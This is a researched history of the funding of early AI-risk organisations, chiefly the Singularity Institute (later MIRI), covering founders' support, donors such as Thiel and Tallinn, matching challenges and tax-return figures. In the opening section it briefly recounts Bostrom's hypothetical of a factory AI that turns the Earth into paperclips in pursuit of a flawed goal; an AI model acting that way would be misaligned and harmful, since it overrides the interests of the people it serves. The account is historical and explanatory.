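# Funding and donors of AI risk work between 2000 and 2013

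## The organisations and how their money can be traced

Between 2000 and 2013, a handful of small organisations in the United States and Britain worked on AI risk, the possibility that artificial intelligence more capable than humans causes a catastrophe, such as human extinction. A few wealthy individuals paid for much of that work. Several hundred smaller donors also contributed, and a little money came from universities. Most of the surviving record concerns the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American charity founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in early 2013.

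The sums were small. The institute held about $32,450 at the end of 2004, according to Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's tax returns (SIAI is its old abbreviation). At the end of 2013 its net assets (what it owned less what it owed) were $1,778,189, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a ProPublica page of data from the same kind of return.

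### What the money was for

GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, described the worry behind the work in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Some time this century people may build systems that do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as humans, and far more capable systems could follow quickly. If the makers of such a system gave it a flawed goal, it might pursue that goal at humanity's expense. GiveWell borrowed an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and converts the Earth into paperclips. The AI understands what people want but pursues the goal its makers gave it.

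Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and later one of the main donors, wrote in MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) that humans dominate the planet because they are the most intelligent species on it, and that "this century we are going to cede that crown to machines".

The Singularity Institute's proposed remedy was Friendly AI, its name for a smarter-than-human AI whose goals stay good for humanity. At first the institute meant to build one. In a notice that the Foresight Institute (2001) posted on its website, Singularity Institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky said the long-term purpose was to design and teach a "seed AI", a program able to understand and improve itself. The earliest donors were therefore paying for a plan to build such an AI, with safety as part of the design.

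The institute's declared aim on its tax returns changed over the years, as Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* shows. Until 2006 the aim was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 the institute added fostering a research community, and in 2010 it added improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology in general. By 2013 the aim was to make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and building such an intelligence came last on the list, to be done "as necessary".

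Donations paid for the time of a few people and for some events. At the end of 2010 MIRI listed up to four resident researchers, a programme that brought in students and recent graduates for two or three months at a time, a draft book on rationality, and a public conference that had drawn more than 600 people.

Hardly any of this work suited the bodies that normally pay for research. Sandberg (2024) explains in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that academic funders prefer work with prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious home in one discipline, and that his own institute at Oxford began with none of these. Sandberg is an insider, and insiders seldom conclude that the funders were right, but GiveWell, an outside observer, reported something consistent with his account. It found that mainstream computer scientists had given the risk limited attention until a widely signed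 open letter in 2015. Grant committees recruit their reviewers from the mainstream, so a proposal on Friendly AI would have had few supporters among them. The European Union did fund research at Sandberg's institute between 2006 and 2008, but on the ethics of human enhancement.

### The four organisations

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the **Singularity Institute** on 27 July 2000. It ran the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference, from 2006 to 2012, and in 2009 it started Less Wrong, a discussion site on rationality from which many of its later donors came. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and put the new name into its old web pages, so its fundraising appeal of December 2010 now uses a name the organisation did not take until two years later.

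Bostrom founded the **Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)**, a research group at Oxford University, in 2005, at first for three years. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the initial money was a small portion of a very large gift to the university by James Martin. AI was only one of FHI's subjects and, by Sandberg's account, became a major focus only around 2010 and 2011, so only part of its early budget counts as spending on AI risk.

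**The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).** The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Tallinn announced this Cambridge centre in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding, according to the 2013 progress report *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. Tallinn donated the money to set it up. Its remit covers threats to human survival from new technologies, including AI.

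**The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)**, in Berkeley, California, teaches techniques for clearer thinking and better decisions. EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* names Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as its founders in 2012. Its link with AI is indirect. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk, and Salamon, who worked at the Singularity Institute, volunteered in 2011 to work on the problem. CFAR developed within the institute and then became a separate charity.

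### What a tax return shows

The Singularity Institute and CFAR are both 501(c)(3) organisations, named after a section of the American tax code. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, lists the conditions in *Exemption Requirements*. The organisation must exist and operate only for purposes such as charity, education or science. Its earnings may not go to private owners. Lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work, and it must stay out of election campaigns. In exchange, it pays no federal income tax on its charitable income, and donors to most such organisations can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. This makes giving cheaper, most of all for people with high tax rates. The Singularity Institute gained this status in its first year. Yudkowsky announced it on 8 April 2001 in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, and the institute began taking donations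 at once.

Charities with this status must file Form 990 each year, a return that anyone may read. It lists revenue and spending by type, officers' pay, and what the charity owns and owes. Small charities may file a shorter version, Form 990-EZ, so the choice of form is a clue to size. For 2002, the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 and Form 990-EZ* (2003) reserved the short form for organisations with gross receipts under $100,000 and total assets under $250,000. The institute filed the short form that year, so it was below both limits. It did so again for 2003, 2004 and 2008, but the IRS has raised the limits over time, so the 2008 filing does not show that the institute had shrunk.

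The public usually cannot identify a charity's donors from its Form 990. A charity must normally tell the IRS who gave it $5,000 or more in the year, on an attachment called Schedule B, according to *Reporting Donors on Schedule B of Form 990* by ECFA, an American body that accredits Christian charities. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* explains that charities can generally withhold these names from the public. The main exceptions are private foundations and political organisations, and the Singularity Institute was neither. Donors who gave less than $5,000 are not usually named even in the confidential part of the form.

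The institute's return for 2009 is more informative than most. It details large gifts from 2006 to 2009, apparently as part of the calculation for the public support test, which requires a public charity to draw a minimum share of its support from a broad base. Reinhart built much of his table of big donors from this return, and he warned that the table was incomplete.

MIRI itself also names donors on its *Transparency and Financials* page, which lists everyone who has given at least $500,000 since 2000, a few of them as anonymous investors. The page links to a longer list of people who gave $5,000 or more and wanted to be acknowledged. These are running totals with no yearly amounts, and most of the money on the top list may well have arrived after 2013. An older version of the page places the Thiel Foundation, investor Peter Thiel's charity, above Tallinn, and the current version reverses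 their order. If the order follows the size of donations, as it seems to, Tallinn's later gifts moved him up, and the current list is a poor guide to which donor mattered more in 2010.

Charities fill in their own returns, and they make mistakes. Reinhart noticed that the institute's 2006 return opens with $95,105 in hand, although the previous year's figures imply $165,284. The difference of $70,179 is close to the institute's estimate of roughly $72,000 in programme spending for 2005, so he concluded that somebody had left part of the spending out of one section and that no money had gone missing. MIRI's posted reports by independent accountants begin only with 2012, and those for 2012 to 2015 are reviews, which are less thorough than audits. The figures also lack detail. The law did not require the institute to break down its programme spending in detail, and Reinhart asked it to do so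 voluntarily.

Coverage is also uneven. MIRI posts a tax return for every year from 2000, but ProPublica's ready-made figures start in 2010, so readers have to open the scanned forms for earlier years. Reinhart had no data for 2000 or 2001.

FHI and CSER were parts of British universities and did not file Form 990, so most of what is publicly known about their income comes from their own reports and from donors' announcements.

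### Matching challenges

From late 2005 the institute raised much of its money through matching challenges, in which large donors promise to add a set amount for each dollar that other people give before a deadline, up to a limit.

The appeal of December 2010 was typical. Tallinn and Edwin Evans, the head of a mobile software company, promised to match every gift to the institute dollar for dollar until 20 January 2011, up to a total of $125,000. Donors reached the limit, and MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) announced a total of $250,000, including the matching money.

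The deadline prompts much of the giving. On the final day of an earlier challenge, in February 2010, Razib Khan (2010), in *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*, relayed to his *Discover* magazine readers that the institute was $11,840 short of a $100,000 goal and that this was the last chance to have a gift doubled.

The $250,000 already includes the matchers' half, so adding Tallinn's and Evans's pledges to it would count that money twice. Readers also cannot tell from this kind of announcement whether the matchers would have given their share anyway.

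### Why the totals disagree

Published figures for the institute's income in a given year differ, most often because they cover different periods. The institute's Form 990 covers January to December, but its winter appeals ran across the New Year. The one described above began on 21 December, and MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) stayed open until 5 January 2013. Some of the promised money arrived as late as February. MIRI explains in its *2013 in Review* (2014) that it therefore counts a fundraising year from March to March, and warns that the results will not match its tax returns.

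For 2013, MIRI's own list of gifts adds up to some $330,000 more than the contributions on its return. The list, which covers the year from March 2013, totals about $1,659,000, while the return shows $1,329,419 in contributions, meaning gifts. Total revenue on the return was $1,722,383, and sales of assets made up nearly all the difference between revenue and contributions. The published figures do not allow a full reconciliation of the list with the return, but the different months must account for some of the gap. MIRI's list also includes $89,000 of gifts in kind, and it values the largest gift of the year, in the cryptocurrency XRP, at the market price when the gift arrived, although MIRI had by then sold only about a quarter of the coins. MIRI called its donation figures approximate and revised them after publication, when it had tidied its donor database.

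Conference tickets also complicate the figures, because they count as revenue and not as gifts. In 2011 about 30 per cent of the institute's revenue came from "program services", the heading under which it reported income from the Summit, so total revenue for that year greatly overstates what donors gave. But MIRI believed that some supporters bought a ticket instead of donating, or donated less because they had bought one, so contributions alone understate what supporters paid.

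During 2012 CFAR operated partly inside the Singularity Institute, which recorded gifts for rationality training in the same books as gifts for AI work. By January 2013, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), CFAR was a separate charity that relied entirely on its own funding, and some donors had moved to it, as both organisations had planned. A fall in those donors' gifts to MIRI in 2013 is therefore not evidence that they had lost interest. MIRI found the two sets of donations and expenses for 2012 hard to separate, and its comparison of the years leaves them combined.

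## The founders' money and its end, 2000–2005

For its first two years, the Singularity Institute relied on funding from two of its three founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins. They paid the third, Eliezer Yudkowsky, to do research and gave him somewhere to live.

Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur. He and Yudkowsky met on the Extropy chat list, a mailing list for futurists, according to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog post that reproduces the institute's Wikipedia article from that November. Both men believed that, with enough effort and money, people could within a few decades build an AI able to improve its own design. The article is one of the fullest accounts of these years, but it reads as if a supporter wrote it, so its claims are worth checking against other documents where those exist.

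### What the Atkinses paid for

Yudkowsky described the terms of the Atkinses' support only when it ended. He wrote in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (2002) that he held a research fellowship worth $24,000 a year and lived rent-free on property they owned. He guessed that a new donor would have to pay about $32,000 a year to leave him as well off, which implies the housing was worth roughly $8,000 a year.

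If the fellowship began with the institute in July 2000 and ran until the end of October 2002, those figures imply that it cost the Atkinses roughly $54,000 and that the housing was worth roughly another $18,000. They may have paid other costs too. The institute did not begin taking donations until April 2001, when it received its tax exemption, so it had few other sources of money in its first eight months.

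The Atkinses are not listed on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Top Contributors* page, the longer of its two public donor lists. Their absence is weak evidence of how much they gave, because they may not have wanted to be listed, and the institute may never have counted free housing as a donation.

### What the money was meant to build

In January 2000, before the institute existed, Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity*, which described the technologies and efforts needed to reach the "singularity", by which he meant the creation of an intelligence smarter than any human. He proposed building a seed AI, which would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". By September, according to Timelines, he had marked large parts of the document obsolete, partly because the institute now existed and partly because his ideas about AI design had changed. He kept the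 goal of building a seed AI.

The fellowship produced mostly writing. In May 2001 the institute released a short book on the theory of seed AI, and in June it released *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length work by Yudkowsky on how to give such a program benevolent goals. Its central claim was that an AI would have only the complex tendencies its programmers had painstakingly put there, so neither arrogance nor empathy would appear by itself.

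The institute also tried to write software. On 23 July 2001 it announced that work had begun on Flare, an open-source programming language, under the developer Dmitriy Myshkin. The designers took features from Python, Java, Lisp and several other languages, with the demands of seed AI in mind. The project was still active that December, when the institute acquired the domain flare.org for it.

Published accounts disagree about when Flare ended. The Wikipedia article copied in *Yudkowsky* says the institute quietly shelved it less than a year after the launch, so by the summer of 2002. Timelines puts the official cancellation in 2003. Both may be right, if the work stopped some months before anyone announced it. The dates matter because the Atkinses withdrew in November 2002, so the later date alone might suggest that Flare ended for lack of money. According to the article, the institute's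 analysts had decided that inventing a new language to solve the problem of AI showed ignorance of the theory the problem rested on. This explanation is easier to believe because the article is friendly to the institute and the admission is embarrassing.

### The withdrawal of November 2002

In early November 2002, Brian Atkins told the institute's supporters that he and Sabine could no longer support it materially because of "a long series of personal financial issues". He stressed that this was the only reason and that the couple still thought the institute well worth helping. Both would stay on its board of directors. He wrote that the decision would not affect the institute's plans or the donations in its main fund, which continued to grow. The only change would be that Yudkowsky's fellowship would need another source of money.

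This was accurate as bookkeeping, but the fellowship was nearly everything the institute did, and the "only effect" of the withdrawal fell on its entire full-time staff. The Wikipedia article counted the executive director hired in 2004 as the institute's second full-time employee, so Yudkowsky was the only one in 2002.

The institute could not use its main fund to take over the payments, because Yudkowsky was a director as well as its research fellow. Under the institute's policy, only gifts that donors had marked for the fellowship could pay for it, so the institute could have money in the bank and still be unable to pay him. He noted that the law did not require this. The tax returns are consistent with his account. In *SIAI—An Examination*, Reinhart found a note in them that no public funds went into Yudkowsky's research grants, because he was also an officer. The rule was presumably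 meant to reassure general donors that a director was not paying himself with their money.

Yudkowsky answered Atkins's announcement on 7 November with an appeal. He wrote that he was not in immediate trouble, because an earlier major donor had made a stopgap gift to cover four months from November and he had some savings. After that he would live on the savings until they ran dangerously low, then look for a job that left him enough energy to continue some of the work. He said he would consider this scenario "a failure", because he did not think the work could realistically be done part-time. He expected that a fellowship of $24,000 without the free housing would be enough to survive on but would probably rule out travel to conferences.

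He had little hope of large foundations. Their fields of interest were too narrow for a project that fitted no category, and their funding cycles were so long that money would take many months to arrive. He also thought that their committees consisted of people "afraid of looking foolish to each other". But he could now ask a foundation to pay for a specific project with a specific price, which he saw as an advantage of his new position. He named Ashoka, which backs social entrepreneurs, as a good prospect, and had already asked someone to consider nominating him. Small foundations controlled by one or two founders seemed more promising than the big ones, because their founders could decide quickly and did not have to justify the decision to anyone. He thought individuals were the most likely to give.

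The forecast was good, as individuals and foundations controlled by individuals supplied most of the institute's known large gifts over the next decade. Yudkowsky's explanation of why the big foundations would refuse is more questionable. Sandberg later gave a similar account of academic funders, but both men were describing people who might turn them down. A foundation officer in 2002 would also have had little evidence by which to judge the institute. It had one full-time employee, had published most of his work itself, and had just dropped its only software project. The main work with outside editors was a chapter on the design of general intelligence, which Yudkowsky had circulated in April 2002 before it appeared in a collection edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin.

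### The accounts from 2002 to 2005

The institute's tax returns show that it was a very small charity. Money was tight after the Atkinses left, but according to Reinhart, the institute took in more than it spent in every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008. It had so few commitments that it could cut its spending to match its income. The financial risk fell on the person whose pay depended on earmarked donations.

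The institute's short return for 2002 puts its gross receipts that year under $100,000. According to the Wikipedia article, 2002 was the institute's best year yet, and funding had doubled every year since the founding. Any such growth started from almost nothing, because the institute existed for only five months of 2000 and could not accept donations for the first three months of 2001. If income doubled in 2002 to less than $100,000, it was below $50,000 in 2001, and a $24,000 fellowship would have been a large part of the budget.

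Yudkowsky's pay appears in the returns as grants for AI research from 2002 to 2005 and as salary from 2006. He received grants in both 2003 and 2004, so somebody replaced at least part of the Atkinses' money after the stopgap gift ran out at the end of February 2003. The public filings do not show who did.

At the end of 2004 the institute had about $32,450, almost exactly what Yudkowsky had said in 2002 it would cost to support him for a year. By then the institute also had an executive director.

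The institute did much better in 2005 and began 2006 with $95,105, nearly three times what it had a year before. The 2005 return implies that the balance grew by about $132,800 before deducting the spending that Reinhart found missing, so the institute must have taken in at least that much during the year. It also switched to the full Form 990 for 2005, as a charity of that size would have to if the 2002 limit still applied. Some of the money may have come in the last days of December, after the investor Peter Thiel had offered to match other people's gifts.

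### An executive director and a list of nine donors

In April 2003, a few weeks after the stopgap gift was due to run out, Yudkowsky told SL4, a mailing list on superintelligent AI and related subjects, that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He also hoped to write a book on rationality that would attract such programmers. The institute took almost a year to fill the executive director position.

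Tyler Emerson became executive director, and the institute's second full-time employee, in March 2004. He had helped to organise the first Accelerating Change conference, a futurist meeting at Stanford University. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin, dated the announcement to 4 March, while the Wikipedia article gives 11 March as the date he was hired. The bulletin listed his fields as nonprofit management, marketing, "relationship fundraising", leadership and planning. His task was to build a larger and more cohesive community with the resources to develop Friendly AI.

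The bulletin shows how much there was to do. It thanked everyone who had given in March and April 2004, and the list has nine entries:

| Donor | Gift |
|---|---|
| Edwin Evans | $7,000 |
| Mikko Rauhala | $1,200 |
| Jason Joachim | $150 a month |
| David Hansen | $100 a month |
| Jason Abu-Aitah, Aaron McBride and Ashley Thomas | $10 a month each |
| Michael Wilson | $200 |
| Anonymous | $200 |

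If the monthly donors paid in both months, the total was $9,160, and Evans gave about three-quarters of it. The institute had lost one household's support and again relied on one person. In the spring of 2004, five people were giving monthly. Their gifts came to $280 a month, or $3,360 a year, which would have paid for the old fellowship for seven weeks. Emerson asked every supporter "in principle" to become a regular donor, at $10 or $1,000, presumably because a charity can plan around monthly gifts.

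Some of these people became far more important donors than their first gifts suggested. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute now credits Evans with $639,196, Rauhala with $67,851 and Joachim with $44,100. The first two totals include matching money that their gifts attracted, so they overstate what the donors themselves gave. Still, the small circle Emerson was writing to in 2004 included one of the institute's largest long-term donors.

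Emerson's other projects that year cost little and relied on volunteers. In April Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for two years, became part-time advocacy director. In July, two days before the film *I, Robot* came out, the institute launched a website on the weaknesses of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The popular technology site Slashdot linked to it.

Michael Roy Ames, another volunteer, set up a Canadian branch in 2004. The Canada Revenue Agency recognised it as a charitable organisation, so Canadians could claim tax relief on their gifts, which they normally can't do when they give to an American charity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists Ames as having given $12,500 over the years.

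### The challenge of 2004

The bulletin of May 2004 also announced a two-stage fundraiser called the "Challenge Grant Challenge". First the institute had to find major donors willing to pledge a combined $10,000 in matching money. It would then open a 90-day drive in which those donors matched everyone else's gifts up to that sum, for a possible total of $20,000. Jason Joachim, who already gave $150 a month, made the first pledge, of $2,000.

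All of the money was for what the bulletin accurately called "a subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. The full $20,000 would have covered ten months of the old fellowship, or only seven and a half months at the rate he had thought necessary once he had to pay rent. Eighteen months after the Atkinses withdrew, the institute was still raising money for its researcher's living costs a few months at a time.

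The drive seems to have succeeded. The Wikipedia article reports that a "Fellowship Challenge Grant" ran from July to October 2004 and raised $35,000. The name differs slightly, but the purpose and length match the drive in the bulletin, and a July start would mean that the remaining $8,000 of pledges arrived within about two months. The plan allowed for at most $20,000, so either the matching donors raised their limit or the total includes unmatched gifts.

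The only source for the $35,000 figure is this one friendly article. The tax return shows a year-end balance of $32,450, which is as consistent with a smaller autumn drive as with one that raised $35,000. If the figure is right, the drive raised enough to support Yudkowsky for about thirteen months at his own estimate of $32,000 a year, and he could expect a full year's pay for the first time since 2002.

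### The October appeal

The institute kept asking for donations, and in October 2004 its appeal "Donate Today and Tomorrow" started a discussion on SL4 about whether donors should be the ones paying for the work. One suggestion was that Yudkowsky should get a university to pay him, since universities pay people to do research.

Robin Lee Powell, a member of the list, thought his lack of a doctorate pretty much ruled this out. Jeff Medina (2004), in *Re: SIAI: Donate Today and Tomorrow*, disagreed. He pointed out that many respected journals review papers without knowing who wrote them, so a missing degree need not prevent publication. He added that a record of good research counts for more than a degree when universities hire, and that the physicist Freeman Dyson had spent his career as a professor without a doctorate.

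If the missing degree did turn out to be a problem, Yudkowsky could get one. Doctoral students receive a living stipend and research support, which Medina thought might well leave him better off than he was. Some programmes outside the United States require no coursework, and a few universities, such as the University of Technology in Sydney, award doctorates for work the candidate has already published.

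Dyson is a weak example, since few people without a doctorate have a record like his. A doctorate by publication would also have been difficult for someone whose institute had published most of his work. The stipend was the serious suggestion, because it would have covered his living costs for several years at a time without any donors, whereas the institute's fundraising drives covered only months.

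A university department would have had to accept Friendly AI as a subject and find someone to supervise it, at a time when mainstream computer scientists paid little attention to AI risk. A student would also have had to satisfy examiners, and might have ended up working on whatever they were willing to pass. Private donors asked for much less, which gave people who wanted this particular work done a reason to keep paying for it themselves. Yudkowsky stayed at the institute, which paid him by grant through 2005 and then by salary.

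### What happened to the plan to build an AI

By May 2004 the institute had still not started building its planned seed AI. Its bulletin that month described "an upcoming software development project" to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad abilities like a human's. According to the bulletin, the design was close to complete, but much theoretical work remained on making the AI friendly. The development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. The institute was looking for more, and suitable volunteers might be able to start at once.

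The bulletin gives a reason for the delay other than lack of money. The institute had a policy of not starting any project that might endanger humanity until it had proved that the net result would be good for everyone. Under that rule, a large gift in 2003 could have paid for more theory and for recruitment, but not for an early start on the software. The policy reflected a change in Yudkowsky's thinking. According to Timelines, he realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. He therefore had a reason to wait, rather than build a very intelligent machine quickly in the expectation that it would be good.

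The Atkinses' money had never been enough to build an AI, because it supported one man and the plan called for a team of programmers. Their withdrawal endangered the theoretical work, which had to come first.

Theoretical work continued, though perhaps more slowly. Timelines has six entries for 2001, six for 2002 and three for 2003, one of which is the cancellation of Flare. Its compiler has flagged 2003 as thinly covered, so the drop may only reflect a gap in the chronology. Yudkowsky published an introduction to Bayesian reasoning (a method of revising beliefs as evidence comes in) in 2003, and "Collective Volition", a proposal for how an AI might work out what people would really want, in 2004. This work needed no equipment or colleagues, which is probably why it could continue with so little money.

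Losing its main source of money most clearly affected whom the institute hired. It used its next full-time post for an executive director with a background in fundraising and outreach. In February 2005 it moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its donors and supporters lived. The move brought Yudkowsky, who had once lived rent-free, to one of the most expensive regions in the United States, so the institute must have valued being near its donors highly. Anissimov followed in August and became a full-time employee, also to work on advocacy. A British software engineer named Michael Wilson had joined as an associate researcher in June 2004 (a Michael Wilson had also given $200 that spring), but the institute had not assembled the team of programmers.

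In November 2005, the Wikipedia article still described the institute as "tentatively planning" to write its AI in C++ or Java once a full-scale effort began. The following month, the institute opened a drive to raise $100,000, five times its 2004 target, with Thiel as the matching donor.

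## Peter Thiel and the first large donors, 2006–2010

In February 2006 Peter Thiel put up $100,000 for the Singularity Institute, more than the institute had held at the start of that year. Thiel had co-founded the payment company PayPal, made tens of millions of dollars when eBay bought it in 2002, and become the first outside investor in Facebook. Over the next few years he was the institute's best-known donor and probably its largest.

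### How Thiel came to the institute

According to Timelines, the institute won Thiel as a donor while Tyler Emerson was executive director, so no earlier than March 2004. *The Optimist*, a book about the AI industry quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*, dates his funding from 2005. That fits the institute's first challenge with Thiel, which opened in December 2005, though he provided the matching money two months later. Thiel suggested an earlier date in a talk at the Oxford Union, partly transcribed in New Savanna's *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), where he said he had started "getting involved in all these things" twenty years before. He may have followed the subject before giving, or he may have been rounding.

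Thiel explained his motive at the 2009 Singularity Summit, on a panel with Yudkowsky and the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey. The moderator asked when each of them had realised they wanted to change the world. According to The New Atlantis, Thiel answered that he had known from a young age that he wanted to be an entrepreneur, and that once he found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

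The $100,000 was nearly three times what the institute's 2004 drive had reportedly raised. This figure rests on weaker evidence than some later gifts do: reports of the challenge and what the institute said in conversation years later, rather than a tax return.

In 2006 Thiel also helped create the Singularity Summit at Stanford University, together with the institute and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, author of the bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*. He hosted the second Summit the following year and opened it with a party at his San Francisco townhouse. *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007), the event's announcement, advertised tickets at $50. The interviewer in Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* met Thiel at the party, among perhaps a hundred guests from the technology world, and described him as an adviser to the institute. He did not sit on its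 board, so he had no formal vote on how it spent his money.

### The challenge of May 2007

On 10 May 2007 the Singularity Institute opened a fundraising drive four times as large, to pay for a long-term research programme to develop safe, stable AI systems able to improve themselves. *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"*, a notice on the popular group blog Boing Boing, gave the target as $400,000 and named Thiel as the backer. A reader called Tyler, presumably Tyler Emerson, sent in the notice.

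The institute's announcement focused more on growth. *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, a post on the longevity research blog Fight Aging!, quotes it as saying that the institute had built the infrastructure to expand its research, education and outreach, and that the challenge would help pay for that year's expansion. The institute had just announced several new staff and had brought Kurzweil onto its board.

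The post also quotes the main pledge without naming the speaker, but the terms match other reports of Thiel's share. The speaker promised $200,000, half of the matching fund, and another $50,000 if donors matched half of the challenge within the first 45 days (by 24 June). Other matching donors were to supply the rest of the fund. The bonus, which the institute's 2004 drive had lacked, gave people a reason to give early.

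It is unclear how much the 2007 drive raised. When supporters discussed a later matching challenge online, one recalled that the drive had not even reached halfway by its deadline. Another replied that it had made "more like $270K". Both said they were writing from memory.

Thiel's recorded giving is limited evidence of whether the drive met its goal. He is listed as giving $125,000 in 2007, a figure that apparently comes from the institute's tax return for 2009. If donors had met the whole challenge, he would have owed at least $200,000. Unless he paid part of his pledge in 2008, the drive must have fallen short, which is consistent with both recollections.

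The size of the shortfall depends on whether the $270,000 includes the matching money. If it counts only what other people gave, and Thiel covered half of the match, his share would have been $135,000, close to the recorded $125,000, and the drive would have reached about two-thirds of its target. But the $270,000 may include the match, as the total in the institute's announcement of its 2010–11 challenge later did. Other people would then have given only about $135,000, a third of the target, and the first commenter would also be right.

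The first commenter also guessed that Thiel had used the challenge to judge how popular the cause was, and that the disappointing result had probably reduced his later gifts. Any cut was temporary, since by early 2011 he was giving about $250,000 a year, twice the amount recorded for 2007.

### Zahra and Cartmell

Thiel was narrowly the largest donor in 2007, giving $125,000. Robert F. Zahra Jr. gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. Together, the three gave $323,000, most of what the institute received in donations that year.

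On its donor list, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute credits Cartmell with $146,700 in total, about half of which he gave in 2007. Zahra is missing from the list, although his 2007 gift was one of the two largest that year and would by itself place him seventh among the institute's past donors.

The published figures do not show how Zahra's and Cartmell's gifts related to the challenge. The two may have been among the unnamed donors who put up the other half of the matching fund, their gifts may have been among those matched, or they may have given separately. It is therefore unclear how widely the drive was supported. Their gifts add up to $198,000, and if both counted towards the $270,000, two people supplied nearly three-quarters of it and everyone else gave about $72,000.

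### The accounts for 2006 to 2008

Donations to the institute had grown steadily before 2006, but they grew much faster from that year because of new large donors. Its officers' pay also jumped in 2006.

Part of the jump was a change in labelling, because in 2006 the institute began reporting Yudkowsky's pay as salary instead of research grants.

The rest was a real rise in pay, at least for Yudkowsky. In early 2011 the institute's staff told Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell in an interview that Yudkowsky's salary was about $80,000. Yudkowsky has said that it stayed roughly constant from 2008 to 2010, after a 20 per cent rise in 2008, which implies about $67,000 before the rise. The 2009 return shows $95,000, but according to Yudkowsky this included an extra month's pay because of a mistake by the payroll company. Without the extra month, his salary would be about $88,000, and the figure before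 the rise about $73,000.

By 2007 Yudkowsky was earning roughly three times his old fellowship of $24,000, or a little over twice its value with free housing included. He now had to pay rent in Silicon Valley, where a programmer of his ability could have earned more at a company. But because of the large donors, the institute no longer had to raise money for his living costs a few months at a time.

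The officers' total pay fell in each of the next few years. Yudkowsky's pay rose in 2008, so the other officers' pay must have fallen by more than his increase. The institute spent a growing share of its money on programmes, and the Summit first brought in income in 2007.

The Singularity Institute was also hiring. A staff list from some time after Kurzweil joined the board has nine names. Yudkowsky was the research fellow, and Ben Goertzel, co-editor of the book containing Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter, was director of research. A third man directed open-source projects. The other six had titles such as director of outreach, partnerships or venture development. Some of them may have been part-time or unpaid, but the mix of roles fits the 2007 appeal, which asked for money to expand education and outreach as well as research.

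The institute's 2008 deficit seems to have come from spending its 2007 surplus. When three people provide most of a charity's donations, one good year can easily pay for part of the next, so a deficit of this kind is not a sign of distress. It does mean that the institute had grown beyond what its 2008 income could support. In 2009 it cut its costs, while holding a larger Summit and starting a programme for visiting researchers.

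### Thiel's other causes

Thiel was funding several unusual projects at once, and he promised at least one of them more than he promised the Singularity Institute. In September 2006, seven months after the first match, he announced $3.5 million for anti-ageing research through the Methuselah Foundation, which offered a prize for extending the lives of mice. In April 2008 he pledged $500,000 to the new Seasteading Institute, which planned to set up self-governing communities at sea.

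Thiel's anti-ageing pledge was 35 times as large as his 2006 match for the Singularity Institute, and more than twice the total the institute credits him with giving. His seasteading pledge was four times his recorded gift for 2007. He may not have paid exactly what he pledged, but the gap is too wide for that to change the ranking.

Thiel's gifts may reflect the institute's size as much as his priorities, so they are weak evidence that he didn't think AI risk was the most important problem. Even a donor who believed that AI would decide whether humanity survived might give more elsewhere if the institute couldn't use the money. A laboratory working on ageing can always buy more experiments, but in 2006 the institute had very few people who could do the research it wanted. As late as early 2011, its staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding.

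AI risk work and life extension drew on the same people. The blog Fight Aging! called the Singularity Institute the nearest thing the Methuselah Foundation had to a friendly competitor. The two organizations shared major donors, volunteers and supporters, and raised money in much the same places. A wealthy supporter of life extension was therefore a natural person for the institute to approach.

### The "Breakthrough Philanthropy" evening

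In December 2010 Thiel tried to interest other rich people in his causes. He invited about 200 of them to an auditorium at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco, where representatives of eight organisations each spoke for about five minutes. The Singularity Institute appeared alongside the Seasteading Institute, the X Prize Foundation, the Foresight Institute, the Santa Fe Institute, the SENS Foundation (which works on reversing ageing), the transhumanist group Humanity Plus, and Singularity University, which is separate from the Singularity Institute. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* describes the evening.

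The Thiel Foundation offered to match every dollar that guests gave before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per guest for each of the eight organisations. Xconomy's reporter estimated that Thiel might have to pay as much as $1.6 million if every guest gave the maximum to all eight. By the same arithmetic, the Singularity Institute could have received at most $200,000 from the guests and the same amount from Thiel.

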